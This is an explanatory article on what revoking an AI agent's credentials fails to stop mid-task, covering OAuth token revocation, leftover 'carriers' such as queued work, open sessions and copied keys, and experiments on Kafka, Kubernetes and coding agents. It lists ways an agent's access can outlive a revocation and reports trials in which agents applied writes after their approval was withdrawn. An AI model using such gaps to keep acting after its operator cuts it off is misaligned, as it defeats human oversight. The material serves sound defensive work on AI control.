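# What revoking an AI agent's credentials does not stop mid-task

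## What does revoking an agent's credentials do?

Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid before it expires. A credential is anything a program presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a password, key, certificate or token. An operator can use revocation to stop a misbehaving AI agent from outside, because the services the agent uses should refuse its requests once its credentials are invalid. But anything the agent has already started that needs no further permission can go on changing data, running up costs or giving out files after the revocation succeeds.

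Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defines AI agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). As the programmer Simon Willison explains in *What is agentic engineering?*, software sends a language model a prompt and tool definitions, then runs the tools that the model requests. The software returns the results to the model, which requests the next tool, and the loop continues until the task is complete.

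The model produces only text. It affects the world through tools, which might query a database, send an email or start a server. Many of these tools send a request to a service on another machine, which requires a credential before it acts. Revocation is therefore an attractive way to restrain an agent, because it needs no cooperation from the model and works the same way whether the agent is confused, hijacked or pursuing a goal of its own.

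### Access tokens, refresh tokens and the issuer

Many online services handle credentials through OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to someone's data. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the earlier practice, in which users gave applications their passwords. Each application then had more access than it needed, and a user could cut one off only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. OAuth instead gives each application its own credentials, so a user can revoke them separately.

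The standard divides the work among several parties. The client is the application that makes requests, which here means the software running the agent. The resource server, or resource, holds the data or performs the action. The authorization server, or issuer, creates the tokens and records their revocation. A single issuer can supply tokens for many resources. Hardt leaves communication between issuer and resource outside the standard. This causes much of the trouble with revocation, because the issuer records the revocation but the resource has to act on it.

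The issuer gives the client up to two kinds of token. An access token is a short-lived credential that the client presents to the resource with each request. A refresh token lasts longer, and the client sends it only to the issuer, to get new access tokens. The client usually gets both at the start and uses the access token until it expires. The resource then returns an error, the client sends the refresh token to the issuer, and the issuer returns a new access token, sometimes with a new refresh token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the companion standard on bearer tokens, includes a sample issuer reply in which the access token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. An agent running continuously on such tokens would need a new one about 24 times a day.

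Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as a credential that anyone holding it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A copy therefore works as well as the original. If an agent passes its token to a helper program, the resource cannot distinguish the agent from the helper by the token alone. Deleting the token from the agent's memory leaves the helper's copy usable. Revoking the token at the issuer affects every copy, provided that information about the revocation reaches the resource.

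### How a resource checks a token

Whether the resource detects the revocation depends on the kind of token. Hardt allows an access token to be either an identifier that points to a record held elsewhere or signed, self-contained data.

With a self-contained token, the resource validates the token itself. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci, 2021) sets out the steps for the common format, the JSON Web Token. The resource confirms that the token is of the right type, names the expected issuer, names this resource as its intended audience, has a signature that matches one of the issuer's published keys, and has not expired. None of these steps checks for revocation, so a token that the issuer revoked a minute ago still passes, because its signature and expiry time are unchanged. The profile also permits some leeway on the expiry time, usually no more than a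 few minutes, to allow for differences between clocks.

This design saves a call to the issuer on every request, and Bertocci notes that it is particularly common where different organisations run the issuer and the resource. It can also make revocation impossible. According to *RFC9068*, a documentation page for Authlib, a Python library that implements OAuth, an issuer that uses signed tokens does not need to store them. If it doesn't store them, it cannot revoke them, and they remain valid until they expire. Authlib's revocation component for such tokens returns an error when a client submits one.

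Alternatively, the resource can check a token with the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this exchange. The resource sends the token to the issuer, which replies that the token is active or inactive. "Active" generally means that this issuer created the token and that it has not expired or been revoked. After a revocation, the next query returns "inactive" and the resource refuses the request.

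Consulting the issuer every time adds network traffic and load on the issuer, so Richer allows the resource to keep the answer and reuse it for a while. Richer acknowledges that a revoked token can still work during that time. If the answer includes the token's expiry time, Richer forbids keeping the answer past it, and suggests that highly sensitive systems keep no answers at all.

### What the revocation standard requires

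Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) defined the standard way to revoke an OAuth token in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, often called RFC 7009. They wrote it for cases where a user logs out or uninstalls an application and the client then tells the issuer that it no longer needs its tokens, not for stopping a runaway program. They state that the specification does not, in general, aim to counter the theft and abuse of tokens.

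To revoke a token, the client sends it to the issuer. A client that can keep its credentials secret also authenticates itself. The issuer checks that the token belongs to that client and then invalidates it. An operator who wants to stop an agent must therefore send the request as the client or use the issuer's administrative controls, if it provides any. Lodderstedt and colleagues also allow the owner of the data to withdraw a grant, and the issuer to invalidate tokens in response to a threat, independently of this procedure.

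Internet standards distinguish requirements from recommendations and options by the words "must", "should" and "may". The revocation standard uses all three.

| What the issuer does | Status in the standard |
|---|---|
| Revoke a refresh token when the client requests it | Required |
| Revoke an access token when the client requests it | Recommended |
| On revoking a refresh token, also invalidate every access token from the same grant | Recommended, for issuers that can revoke access tokens |
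| On revoking an access token, also revoke the matching refresh token | Optional |

An issuer can thus follow the standard's requirements and still leave an agent with a working credential. If the operator revokes only the refresh token and the issuer cannot revoke access tokens, the agent can get no new access tokens, but the one it holds keeps working until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn deployers to plan for this.

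Revoking only the access token may not stop the agent. If the issuer leaves the refresh token valid, the client can exchange it for a new access token. Jones and Hardt allow a client to request a new token and try again when a resource refuses its current one as expired or revoked. Client software commonly does this automatically, so the agent may continue after one failed request without the model having chosen to evade the revocation. An operator should revoke both tokens, or the whole grant they came from.

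A success code from the issuer does not confirm that it revoked the intended token. The issuer returns the same code whether it has just revoked a valid token or received a string that was never valid, because in both cases the submitted token does not work. An operator who pastes in the wrong token therefore also gets a success code. If the issuer returns a "service unavailable" code, the client must assume that the token still exists.

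Revocation may also not take effect everywhere at once. Lodderstedt and colleagues specify immediate invalidation but acknowledge that, in practice, the change may reach some servers before others. They note that revoking self-contained tokens immediately requires an extra exchange between the issuer and the resource server, for which no standard existed in 2013. They also suggest keeping access tokens short-lived, so that access ends soon after the issuer refuses to provide a new one. This requires more frequent refreshing. An agent running all day would need 288 five-minute tokens.

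### Where no check follows

Revoking an agent's credential has an effect only when a resource later checks that credential against current information. The resource then refuses the agent.

This can happen when the resource keeps using old information. Standards now exist for sending notice of a revocation from an issuer to other systems. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when the notice does not reach a system that needs it. They used 16 cloud machines, eight of which were gateways, programs that stand between an agent and its tools and remember what the agent may do. An issuer sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver had to pass it on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked one receiver from reaching its gateways. That receiver still accepted the notice, stored it and reported success. Of 225 calls in total, 112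 went to its four gateways, which admitted them all, and these calls created real files and database records. The other four gateways admitted none.

The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and again on a second set of machines. The proportion, just under half, follows from how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways, so it does not estimate how often revocation fails in ordinary use. The experiment shows that a revoked permission can still work despite a report of successful delivery.

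In other cases, the check is already over when the operator revokes the credential. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs an example to show that an operator cannot infer from local signs that a task has fully stopped. An agent's task has placed a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees the agent's process exit. Although all of these steps worked, a worker on another machine can still take the message from the queue and turn the reservation into a completed action. According to Zhu and Wang, revoking a token establishes only that the issuer no longer accepts that token. It does not rule out further effects from other credentials derived from the token, permissions that a service has stored, work that a provider has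 accepted, or actions that never involved the token.

The queued message and the reservation are both carriers, meaning things that can carry an agent's authority to a later effect. Zhu and Wang use the word for any live or stored object that can preserve, transmit or exercise authority, including child processes, sessions, timers and retry records. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as any state or computation that carries issued authority towards an effect. It pairs the term with the effect frontier, the last point at which a particular effect can still be prevented. A token is also a carrier, but it is unusually easy to revoke because it has a name and an issuer that can declare it invalid.

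Each carrier has a residual window, which is the time between a revocation and the last moment at which that carrier can still cause an effect. For a token, the first part of the window is the time during which a resource may still accept new requests. If a self-contained token expires at time *e*, the issuer revokes it at time *r*, and the resource allows a leeway of *d* for clock differences, the resource can accept requests for another *e* − *r* + *d*. A one-hour token that the issuer revokes ten minutes after creating it leaves 50 minutes, plus the leeway. If the resource instead checks the token with the issuer and keeps each answer for a period *c*, such as five minutes, the remaining time is at most *c*, because the last answer that the token was valid must date from before the revocation. Two resources can check the same token in different ways, so a revocation may take effect almost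 immediately at one and nearly an hour later at the other.

Other carriers have windows that depend on different things, such as the length of a job or the expiry date of a link, and some have no fixed end. So it helps to treat revocation as only one part of the cutoff, which is everything an operator does to stop an agent's effects.

### An example: the agent stopped at 14:00

We can compare the carriers using an invented case. A company has assigned an agent to move its customer database from one cloud service to another. The agent starts early in the afternoon. Shortly before 14:00, an operator notices that it is copying records it has no reason to touch, and at 14:00 the operator revokes the agent's access and refresh tokens. Suppose the revocation works perfectly, so the issuer invalidates both tokens immediately and every resource rejects them from then on.

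At 14:00 the following carriers still exist:

- a write request that the agent sent to the database at 13:59:59;
- a connection to the database, open since 13:30;
- a one-hour token that a sub-agent, a second agent working for the first, obtained at 13:45;
- an API key, a secret string that identifies a program to a service, which the agent created at 13:20 with no expiry date;
- a refresh token belonging to a tool server, a program that offers the agent actions on other services;
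- a background process with copied cloud credentials, valid until 14:30;
- a batch job that will run until 19:00 under its own identity;
- a download link that the agent made at 13:50, valid for seven days;
- an eight-hour session in a business application, begun at 13:00.

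## Why can a request authorised before the revocation still take effect?

The agent's write request left at 13:59:59, one second before the operator revoked its tokens. Suppose the request reached the database service while the token was still valid, and the service accepted it. Services generally check permission near the start of handling a request and change the stored data near the end. If the revocation falls in between, the service may not check the token again, and the write goes through. Cancelling the tool call in the agent's software may not stop the write, because the request has already left that machine.

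Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, performs several steps between authorising a request and carrying it out. After checking that the sender may make the request, it passes the request through admission controllers, programs that can alter or reject the object the sender wants to create. If they all accept it, Kubernetes validates the object and writes it to its store.

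Programmers call the gap between checking a permission and acting on it "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check the state of a resource before using it, although the state can change in between. In a typical case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, and an attacker replaces the file with a link to another one before the program opens it. A revocation changes the permission rather than the file. MITRE advises programmers who cannot close the gap to shorten it, but warns that this only makes an attack harder. To close the gap, the program has to lock the resource before the check and keep it locked until it has finished using it.

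Agents are prone to this problem because they often read something, decide what to do, and act later. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this weakness in language-model agents, and it used 66 realistic tasks. Its three countermeasures together reduced vulnerabilities in executed runs only from 12% to 8%. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness to be widespread in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after the agent has read it. Checking the page again just before each action blocked every manipulation demonstrated in the paper, but left a small window between the check and the action. Both studies concern changed data rather than withdrawn permission, though a permission check that comes too early fails in the same way.

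### The path from a grant to an effect

Operating systems have the same problem. In *The Flask Security Architecture*, Spencer, Smalley and colleagues (1999) observed that once a system grants permissions, they tend to migrate through it, including into operations already in progress. Revoking a permission usually means changing a stored record, but that does not stop an operation that has already passed its check. The system must find the operation and then abort it, restart it so that it is checked again, or wait for it to finish. Spencer and colleagues consider waiting unsafe in general, because an operation that never finishes would block the revocation indefinitely.

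In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro breaks the path into five links. For the agent's write, they are:

- the grant, which is the standing permission to change the customer database;
- the issued authorisation, which is the service's decision to allow this particular write;
- the carrier, here the accepted request waiting inside the service;
- the effect frontier, here the service's last chance to refuse the change;
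- the effect, which is the changed record.

Revocation withdraws the agent's grant but does not itself cancel requests already authorised under it. It affects a waiting request only if the service checks the grant again before the request takes effect. A request can take effect before there is any visible sign of completion, because the service may store a change before it replies to the sender. Reversing the change afterwards does not count as preventing it.

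### What a report of success may mean

A service that reports a successful revocation could mean several things by it. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three conditions:

- Future-use closure: the grant can produce no new authorisations.
- Effect closure: no authorisation already issued can still lead to an effect that the application rejects.
- Quiescence: no work under the old authorisations can still reach any effect, acceptable or not. In plain terms, all of it has stopped.

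At 14:00:01 the database refuses every new request from the agent, so future-use closure holds. Effect closure does not hold while the write from 13:59:59 is still waiting. A service might also finish all its old requests while the grant can still be used to make new ones, in which case effect closure holds but future-use closure does not. To end a grant completely, an operator needs both future-use closure and effect closure for everything the grant has already authorised.

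Effect closure does not require quiescence. Suppose a program has reviewed a set of code changes on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and sends GitHub a request to merge them. If the request names the exact version the program reviewed, GitHub either merges that version or merges nothing. The merge may still be running, so the work is not quiescent, but it can no longer produce a result the program would reject.

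The difference depends on which effects the application rejects. An operator who has lost trust in an agent may want to reject everything it does under the revoked permission, including work that seemed acceptable earlier. Effect closure then requires that none of the old work can produce an effect. Santos-Grueiro notes that ending a grant under this strict policy matches the complete revocation that Spencer and colleagues sought.

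### A paused request in Kafka

Santos-Grueiro demonstrated the gap between future-use closure and effect closure in Apache Kafka, a system that stores streams of records for other programs to read. Kafka runs on servers called brokers, and access rules determine who may add records to a stream. According to *KIP-801*, the proposal that introduced Kafka's current standard rule checker, Kafka keeps these rules in a shared metadata log. Each broker applies changes from that log, and some brokers may apply them later than others.

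The experiment went as follows:

1. A program asked a broker to add a record.
2. The broker checked the access rule and allowed the request. The experimenter paused the request at this point.
3. The experimenter deleted the access rule.
4. The experimenter waited until every broker had applied the deletion. From then on, no broker would authorise a new request under the old rule.
5. The experimenter released the paused request, and the broker added the record.

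The revocation had fully spread by step 4, and Santos-Grueiro's original model treated it as complete at that point. The model was right that no broker would authorise anything new, but it covered events only up to the permission check. In Kafka, the effect frontier comes later, when the lead broker appends the record to its own log.

Waiting for every broker is still worthwhile. In all ten trials where the experimenter relied on Kafka's own report that it had deleted the rule, a lagging broker accepted a request and added the forbidden record.

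Santos-Grueiro's repair, called Effect Fence, numbers each version of the access rules. When a broker authorises a request, it notes the current number, or epoch. Before adding the record to the log, the broker must open a lease under that epoch, and the lease stays open until the record is in the log. A revocation closes the epoch, so the broker refuses new leases under it, even for requests it authorised earlier. The revocation reports success only when every broker has applied the deletion and all leases under the old epoch have ended.

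With Effect Fence in place, none of ten trials produced a forbidden record after the success report, and all ten permitted writes went through. The design both refuses new use and waits for old requests, and both parts mattered. Santos-Grueiro also tested versions that only refused new use and one that only waited for old requests, and each left a path open in all eight of its runs.

However, a request that already holds a lease still adds its record. The fence delays the success report until this has happened, so the report is true when the operator receives it. Spencer and colleagues' objection to waiting therefore still partly applies. In 120 trials with a stalled request, the fence withheld its report for as long as the old lease was open. New use of the old permission had already stopped, but an operator would have to keep waiting or find another way to end the request.

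The protection also slowed Kafka. With 32 programs writing at once, the full version processed a median of 18.9% fewer records per second than ordinary Kafka, and with 128 programs it processed 15.0% fewer, though individual runs varied widely. Once the brokers' evidence was up to date, the success report came a median of 18.6 milliseconds after the deletion. The prototype covers only ordinary writes by one user to one stream on a fixed set of brokers, and it leaves out Kafka's transactions.

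### Trials on other services

Santos-Grueiro used the same basic procedure to test six paths on four services, including NATS, which passes messages between programs. After the service or application had authorised some work, the experimenter held it up, changed the permission or the circumstances, and waited for the usual sign that the change had succeeded. The experimenter then released the work and looked for an effect that the application's policy forbade.

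| Path | What changed after the authorisation | Forbidden effects without repair | Forbidden effects with repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub merge | The code moved to a different version | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | Bind |
| NATS redelivery | NATS delivered the same work again | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Bind |
| Kubernetes, altered object | Another step made the object more privileged | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | Recheck |
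| Kubernetes, role-based access | The experimenter deleted the permission | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Recheck |
| NATS purge | The experimenter emptied the message store | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Fence |
| Kafka write | The experimenter deleted the access rule | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Fence |

In every repaired version, the work that should have succeeded still did, so the repairs did not work simply by refusing everything.

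The Kubernetes role-based access trials come closest to an operator revoking an agent's permission. After a request to create a small configuration record passed the permission check, the experimenter paused it at a later step and deleted the only rule that gave the sender permission. Kubernetes then refused a new request from the same sender, which an operator might reasonably take as proof that the revocation had worked. But it still stored the record from the paused request in all 30 trials.

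In the NATS purge trials, the experimenter removed the stored messages after NATS had passed one of them to a program. The counters for stored and pending messages all read zero, yet the program still published a new record. NATS had emptied its store correctly, but its counters do not cover work that another program has already received.

The trials establish that the gap exists in several widely used systems and that an operator cannot detect it from the usual signs of success. The success rates don't measure how often such failures happen in practice, because the trials deliberately paused the work at the moment that would expose the gap, and Santos-Grueiro chose the six paths for their variety. Only the Kafka trials and the role-based access trials involve a withdrawn permission. The services were behaving within their documented rules, and the NATS maintainers confirmed that the purge's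 behaviour was intended.

### Bind, recheck or fence

The repairs in the table address different causes. Binding attaches the authorisation to one exact effect. GitHub's interface lets the sender of a merge request name the version they reviewed, and GitHub refuses the merge if the code has changed since. The tool server that GitHub provides for AI agents left this option out. In a test of that server, a program read one version, the code changed, and the server merged the new version.

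An agent restricted to that server cannot solve the problem by rereading the current version, because the code may change after the last reading. If the agent then merges, it may merge the wrong code, but if it keeps reading or gives up, it may fail to complete a safe merge. To avoid both risks, the check has to be part of the merge itself.

In the redelivery trials, binding meant giving each authorised piece of work an identifier so that NATS would record its result only once. NATS keeps these identifiers for a limited time. When the experimenter set that time to half a second and repeated the work after 0.8 seconds, NATS recorded the result twice.

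Binding does not help when the operator wants to stop the exact effect that the service authorised. The service instead needs to recheck the permission after the last point at which the permission could have changed, a repair Santos-Grueiro calls "re-enter". In the role-based access trials, Kubernetes repeated the permission check just before storing the record and refused every revoked request. But the check and the storage were still separate steps, so a revocation between them could come too late.

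A fence handles requests that have already passed their last permission check. It can either block them at the point where they would take effect or delay reporting that the revocation succeeded until they have finished. Of these repairs, only a fence lets the operator know when earlier requests have ended. If a grant covers many services, each service needs a fence.

Rechecking authorisation gives the operator the best chance of preventing the agent's database write. A fence that waits for old requests to finish would let the write go through, then correctly report that no old requests remain.

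### What must be true at the moment of commit

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turns the recheck into a general rule called commit-time authorisation. Under this rule, a service should apply a change only if at least one complete and current justification covers exactly that change at the moment the service makes it permanent. A justification can have five parts, illustrated below with an agent trying to change the status of ticket 42 in a support system.

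| Part | What must be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers the exact effect | Approval 3 permits this status change |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps that the effect relies on are complete | The approval is final |
| Binding | The request matches what the approval covers | The ticket, operation and content are the same |
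| Eligibility | The task may still act by this route | Nobody has cancelled this branch of the work |

The service must always check the grant and the binding, and its policy determines which other conditions apply. It must check all the conditions that apply and make the change as one indivisible operation, for example by holding a lock throughout. An earlier check can save effort by rejecting requests that would fail anyway, but its result may no longer hold when the service makes the change.

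The same approval must also meet all the conditions for a change. Suppose someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. Neither approval now permits a change, because approval 3, though still live, is for the old version, and approval 4 has been revoked.

A service that checks each fact separately may still allow a request authorised before the revocation. When it checks for a live approval, it finds approval 3. When it checks for evidence about the current version of the ticket, it finds the evidence that came with approval 4. Both are genuine and current, but nobody gave an approval that combines them. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring every piece of evidence to name the justification it belongs to. In a constructed test, removing this requirement let the combined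 evidence through, and restoring it stopped the write. The other tests and the security advisories contain no example of this mistake, so it remains a possibility rather than an observed failure.

Under the rule, the service may still make a change after one approval has lapsed if a second complete approval covers the same change.

### When another service holds the approval

Checking and writing in one step is easy when one service controls both the approvals and the data. If separate services control them, a lock at one does not stop a change at the other. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service therefore issues a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact change, which the data service uses up as it makes the change.

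In a comparison of several methods, a ticket service that checked only the ticket's version applied changes whose approval was already gone. Rereading the approval just before sending the request caught these cases but missed those where the approval disappeared after that check. The reservation method stopped the changes in both cases. Each combination of method and case gave the same result in all 15 runs.

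These revocations all came before the approval service had issued a reservation. Once issued, a reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it is revoked. In one test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that was due to expire at tick 12. The experimenter revoked the approval at tick 11, but the ticket service would still accept the reservation until tick 12. A request can therefore still take effect after the revocation for at most the lifetime of the reservation, plus an allowance for differences between the two services' clocks.

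Shorter reservations reduce this window but may expire before the change is complete. With 16 programs changing separate items at once and the services running on two cloud machines, 96.75% of changes finished before a 100-millisecond reservation expired, and all finished within 300 milliseconds. So the window can be well under a second in favourable conditions.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) sets a similar cutoff for requests to outside providers, such as payment companies. If the provider can check the authorisation and apply the effect in one transaction, a revocation recorded before that transaction stops the effect. Otherwise, AID-Guard makes its final check when it records the request as submitted. A later revocation prevents further authorisations but does not cancel that request. The operator then has to find out what the provider did with the request rather than assume that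 nothing happened.

### Tests with coding agents and approval systems

There is some evidence that deployed products have had this problem. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about three agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after a relevant change. In one of those five, the agent product OpenClaw ran a queued action after someone had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are a poor guide to how common the problem is across the industry.

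To test the protection, Santos-Grueiro gave agents two historical software bugs to fix and publish, using OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents. After the agent had read the approval to publish, the experimenter withdrew it without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made four attempts without the protection, and the publishing service applied all 12 revoked writes. In 12 matching attempts with the protection, the service applied none. The service also allowed all 12 writes in separate runs where the approval remained valid.

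The code in the unauthorised publications passed its tests, so an operator who checked only whether the task had succeeded would have seen nothing wrong. When the protected service refused them, the agents stopped in one case and in 11 published to a separately approved test site, which their instructions had named as the fallback. Two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, rarely reached the publishing step in any condition, so their results provide little evidence.

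Another experiment used LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. Its approval component shows a person the proposed action, waits for approval, and then carries it out without checking whether the circumstances have changed. Across 23 runs in which the ticket or its approval changed at this stage, LangChain applied all 28 unauthorised writes. The protected version refused all 28 in the matching cases. The model could not have prevented these writes, because it had no turn between the change and the execution.

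### Notifying the agent

Another approach is to tell the agent that its permission has gone. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on services without the protection. The instructions told each model to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent then received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the current status. The table shows how many tasks each model completed through an unauthorised change.

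| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused some of the requests.

A notice made a large difference, especially for the three stronger models. The status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and most of the others used it much less often. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures despite a notice, the model had sent the write together with an earlier step, before any notice could arrive.

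A notice is therefore a useful addition because it lets a cooperative agent stop cleanly or find a permitted alternative, but it is a weak basis for a cutoff. These agents were told to respect a withdrawn approval and had no stated reason to ignore it, whereas an operator usually revokes access because an agent is already doing something it should not.

### Cost and coverage

The protection appears to add little delay. Santos-Grueiro compared it with a simpler program that enforced the same policy on the same evidence. The initial check took an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer, and the whole operation slowed by an average of less than one millisecond, out of roughly 47 to 57. Both programs made the final check, so these figures leave out most of what a service without that check would have to add.

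A check at commit can detect changes only in the facts it covers. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested a similar mechanism on 4,403 constructed actions that had become invalid after their first check. The first check alone let them all through, while a full check at commit stopped every one and still allowed all 5,899 valid actions. Shu then tried the mechanism on 2,560 attacks designed by another research group, some of which relied on facts the check did not cover. A quarter of the attacks still produced an invalid effect.

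Commit-time authorisation also works only if no write bypasses the protected service, as Santos-Grueiro's proofs assume. The proofs do not cover information that has already left the service. In the migration example, a protected database could reject the write from 13:59:59 if the revocation reached it before the write became permanent, but it could not recover the customer records that the agent had already copied. It might also accept a new write made with the API key from 13:20, because that key may count as a separate live grant.

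## What happens to connections that were checked only when they opened?

At 14:00 the agent also has the database connection it opened at 13:30. The database checked the agent's login then, and the agent has been sending commands over the connection since without presenting a credential again. Revoking the agent's tokens does not close the connection.

Authentication establishes who the client is, and authorisation determines whether that client may take a particular action. When a client sends separate web requests, it presents a token with each one, so the service can repeat both checks every time. On a long-lived connection, the service usually authenticates the client once and stores the result. It may then check authorisation for each message, or it may accept all messages without further checks until the connection closes.

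Authorising every message helps only if the service checks current permissions. If it copied the client's permissions when the connection opened, it checks each new message against that old copy and keeps accepting messages after the permissions are revoked.

### Authorisation that continues during use

Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, gave this difference a formal statement. In classic access control, they observed, a system makes its check before granting access, and the access then persists without any more checks. Their model, usage control, adds checks while the access continues. Two of its rules, slightly simplified, are:

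- allowed(subject, object, right) ⇒ preA
- stopped(subject, object, right) ⇐ ¬onA

The preA test runs before access begins, and the onA test runs during it. Both depend on attributes of the subject and the object, such as the subject's group membership. Access can begin only if preA holds, although other rules may still prevent it. A failure of onA is enough to stop access already under way. A database that checks only logins applies the preA rule but not the onA rule.

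Park and Sandhu give the example of a system that periodically checks lists of revoked certificates while a user's access continues, though they noted that systems rarely did this. In principle, the ongoing authorization (onA) must hold at every moment, but they expected systems to test it at intervals or after particular events, so a revocation would take effect at the next test. The model also needs a trusted source of up-to-date attributes, which implementers must provide. The gateways that Liu and colleagues cut off from revocation notices had no such source.

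### WebSockets, event streams and gRPC

A WebSocket is a two-way connection that begins as an ordinary web request. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) lets the server authenticate the client during this opening handshake by any method available to a web server, such as a cookie or a certificate. The messages that follow have no standard place for a credential, so the application has to handle any later check itself. *WebSocket Authentication*, a guide for developers, points out that a token may expire after 15 minutes while a monitoring dashboard keeps its connection open for days.

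Server-sent events travel only from the server to the client. The client sends a web request with its credential, and the server keeps the response open and adds events to it. After a revocation, an open stream can still send the agent information, but the agent cannot use it to send commands.

*The Mercure Protocol*, Dunglas's draft standard built on server-sent events, requires the server to check every private update against the topics the subscriber may read. However, the list of topics comes from the token the subscriber presented when it connected, so these checks do not by themselves detect that the issuer has since revoked the token.

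gRPC is a widely used system for calling functions on other machines. One connection can carry many calls, and the client sends its credentials at the start of each call. A server can therefore refuse a new call after a revocation even on an old connection. But a single call can also be a stream of messages that lasts for hours, and the client does not send its credentials again with each message. An agent that began streaming records into a service at 13:40 could still be adding them at 15:00.

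### SSH, Kubernetes and mutual TLS

SSH gives a user a command line on another machine. The server authenticates the user at login, so deleting the user's key from the server prevents the next login but leaves the current session running. SSH connections renew their encryption keys from time to time, but this does not repeat the login. An agent whose key has been deleted can therefore finish what it had begun, and can also start new work by opening another command line or routing other network traffic through the existing connection.

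Kubernetes has a similar feature, exec, for running commands inside a container, which is an isolated environment for a program. Kubernetes authorises the request that opens the exec stream and then relays input and output. Removing the permission blocks new exec requests but does not close streams that are already open. The idle timeout on these streams is long, commonly four hours, and any activity resets it.

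A Kubernetes watch reports changes to stored objects as they happen. Kubernetes authorises the watch when it starts and by default ends it after a random time between 30 and 60 minutes, mainly to spread out the load of reconnecting clients. The client then has to send a new request, which Kubernetes checks. An operator cannot depend on this time limit, because the client can ask for a different duration.

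With mutual TLS, the client and server each present a certificate when they set up an encrypted connection. The server may check then whether the client's certificate has been revoked. TLS does not repeat the check later, and neither revocation nor expiry of the certificate closes the connection. Even if the connection is closed, the client may still be able to reconnect without presenting its certificate again, because TLS 1.3, the current version, lets a server give the client a ticket for this purpose that is valid for up to seven days. To prevent this, the server has to reject such tickets after a revocation, or check the certificate's status again when a client uses one.

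### Databases

Databases often check a user's identity only at login but check privileges on every request. In PostgreSQL, for example, if an administrator revokes a user's privileges on a table, the change applies to the next statement the user runs, even in a session that is already open. Disabling the user's login blocks new sessions but doesn't end the open one.

| Administrator's change | Effect on a session already open |
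|---|---|
| Withdraw a privilege on a table | Later statements that need the privilege fail |
| Withdraw the account's right to log in | None |
| Change the account's password or let it expire | None |
| Withdraw the right to connect to the database | None |
| Terminate the session | The session ends, and PostgreSQL undoes its unfinished transaction |

Withdrawing table privileges thus blocks later statements that depend on them, but it usually doesn't stop one that is already running. Later statements can also still succeed if the account holds the same privilege through a group or a grant to all users. If the account owns the table, it can grant the privilege back to itself. This is a particular risk in the migration example, because an agent that creates tables in the new database will usually own them.

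To end everything at once, the administrator has to terminate the session. PostgreSQL provides a function for this, but by default it returns "true" once it has sent the termination signal, whether or not the session has ended. If the administrator sets a time limit, the function waits up to that long and reports whether the session ended.

Cloud providers have reduced the risk from stolen database passwords by replacing them with short-lived login tokens. Amazon's managed databases, for example, accept login tokens that are valid for 15 minutes. The database checks the token only when a connection opens. If the agent in the example logged in with such a token at 13:30, the token expired at 13:45, but the session was still open when the operator intervened at 14:00. The short lifetime protects against someone stealing the token and logging in later, but it does not limit how long a session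 can last.

### Tool servers that use MCP over HTTP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to use tool servers. Over HTTP, its current specification gives an open connection little authority of its own. MCP's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the client to send every message as a new HTTP request, and MCP's *Authorization* (2026) requires a token in each request. The server must validate the token and return an error if it is invalid or expired. According to MCP's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision also removed the protocol's own sessions, so a server that needs to keep information between calls must give the client an explicit reference to send back.

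A new tool call after 14:00 should therefore fail, unless the server validates self-contained tokens itself and so cannot detect the revocation. MCP also makes authorisation optional. Local tool servers that communicate over standard input and output get their credentials from their environment instead.

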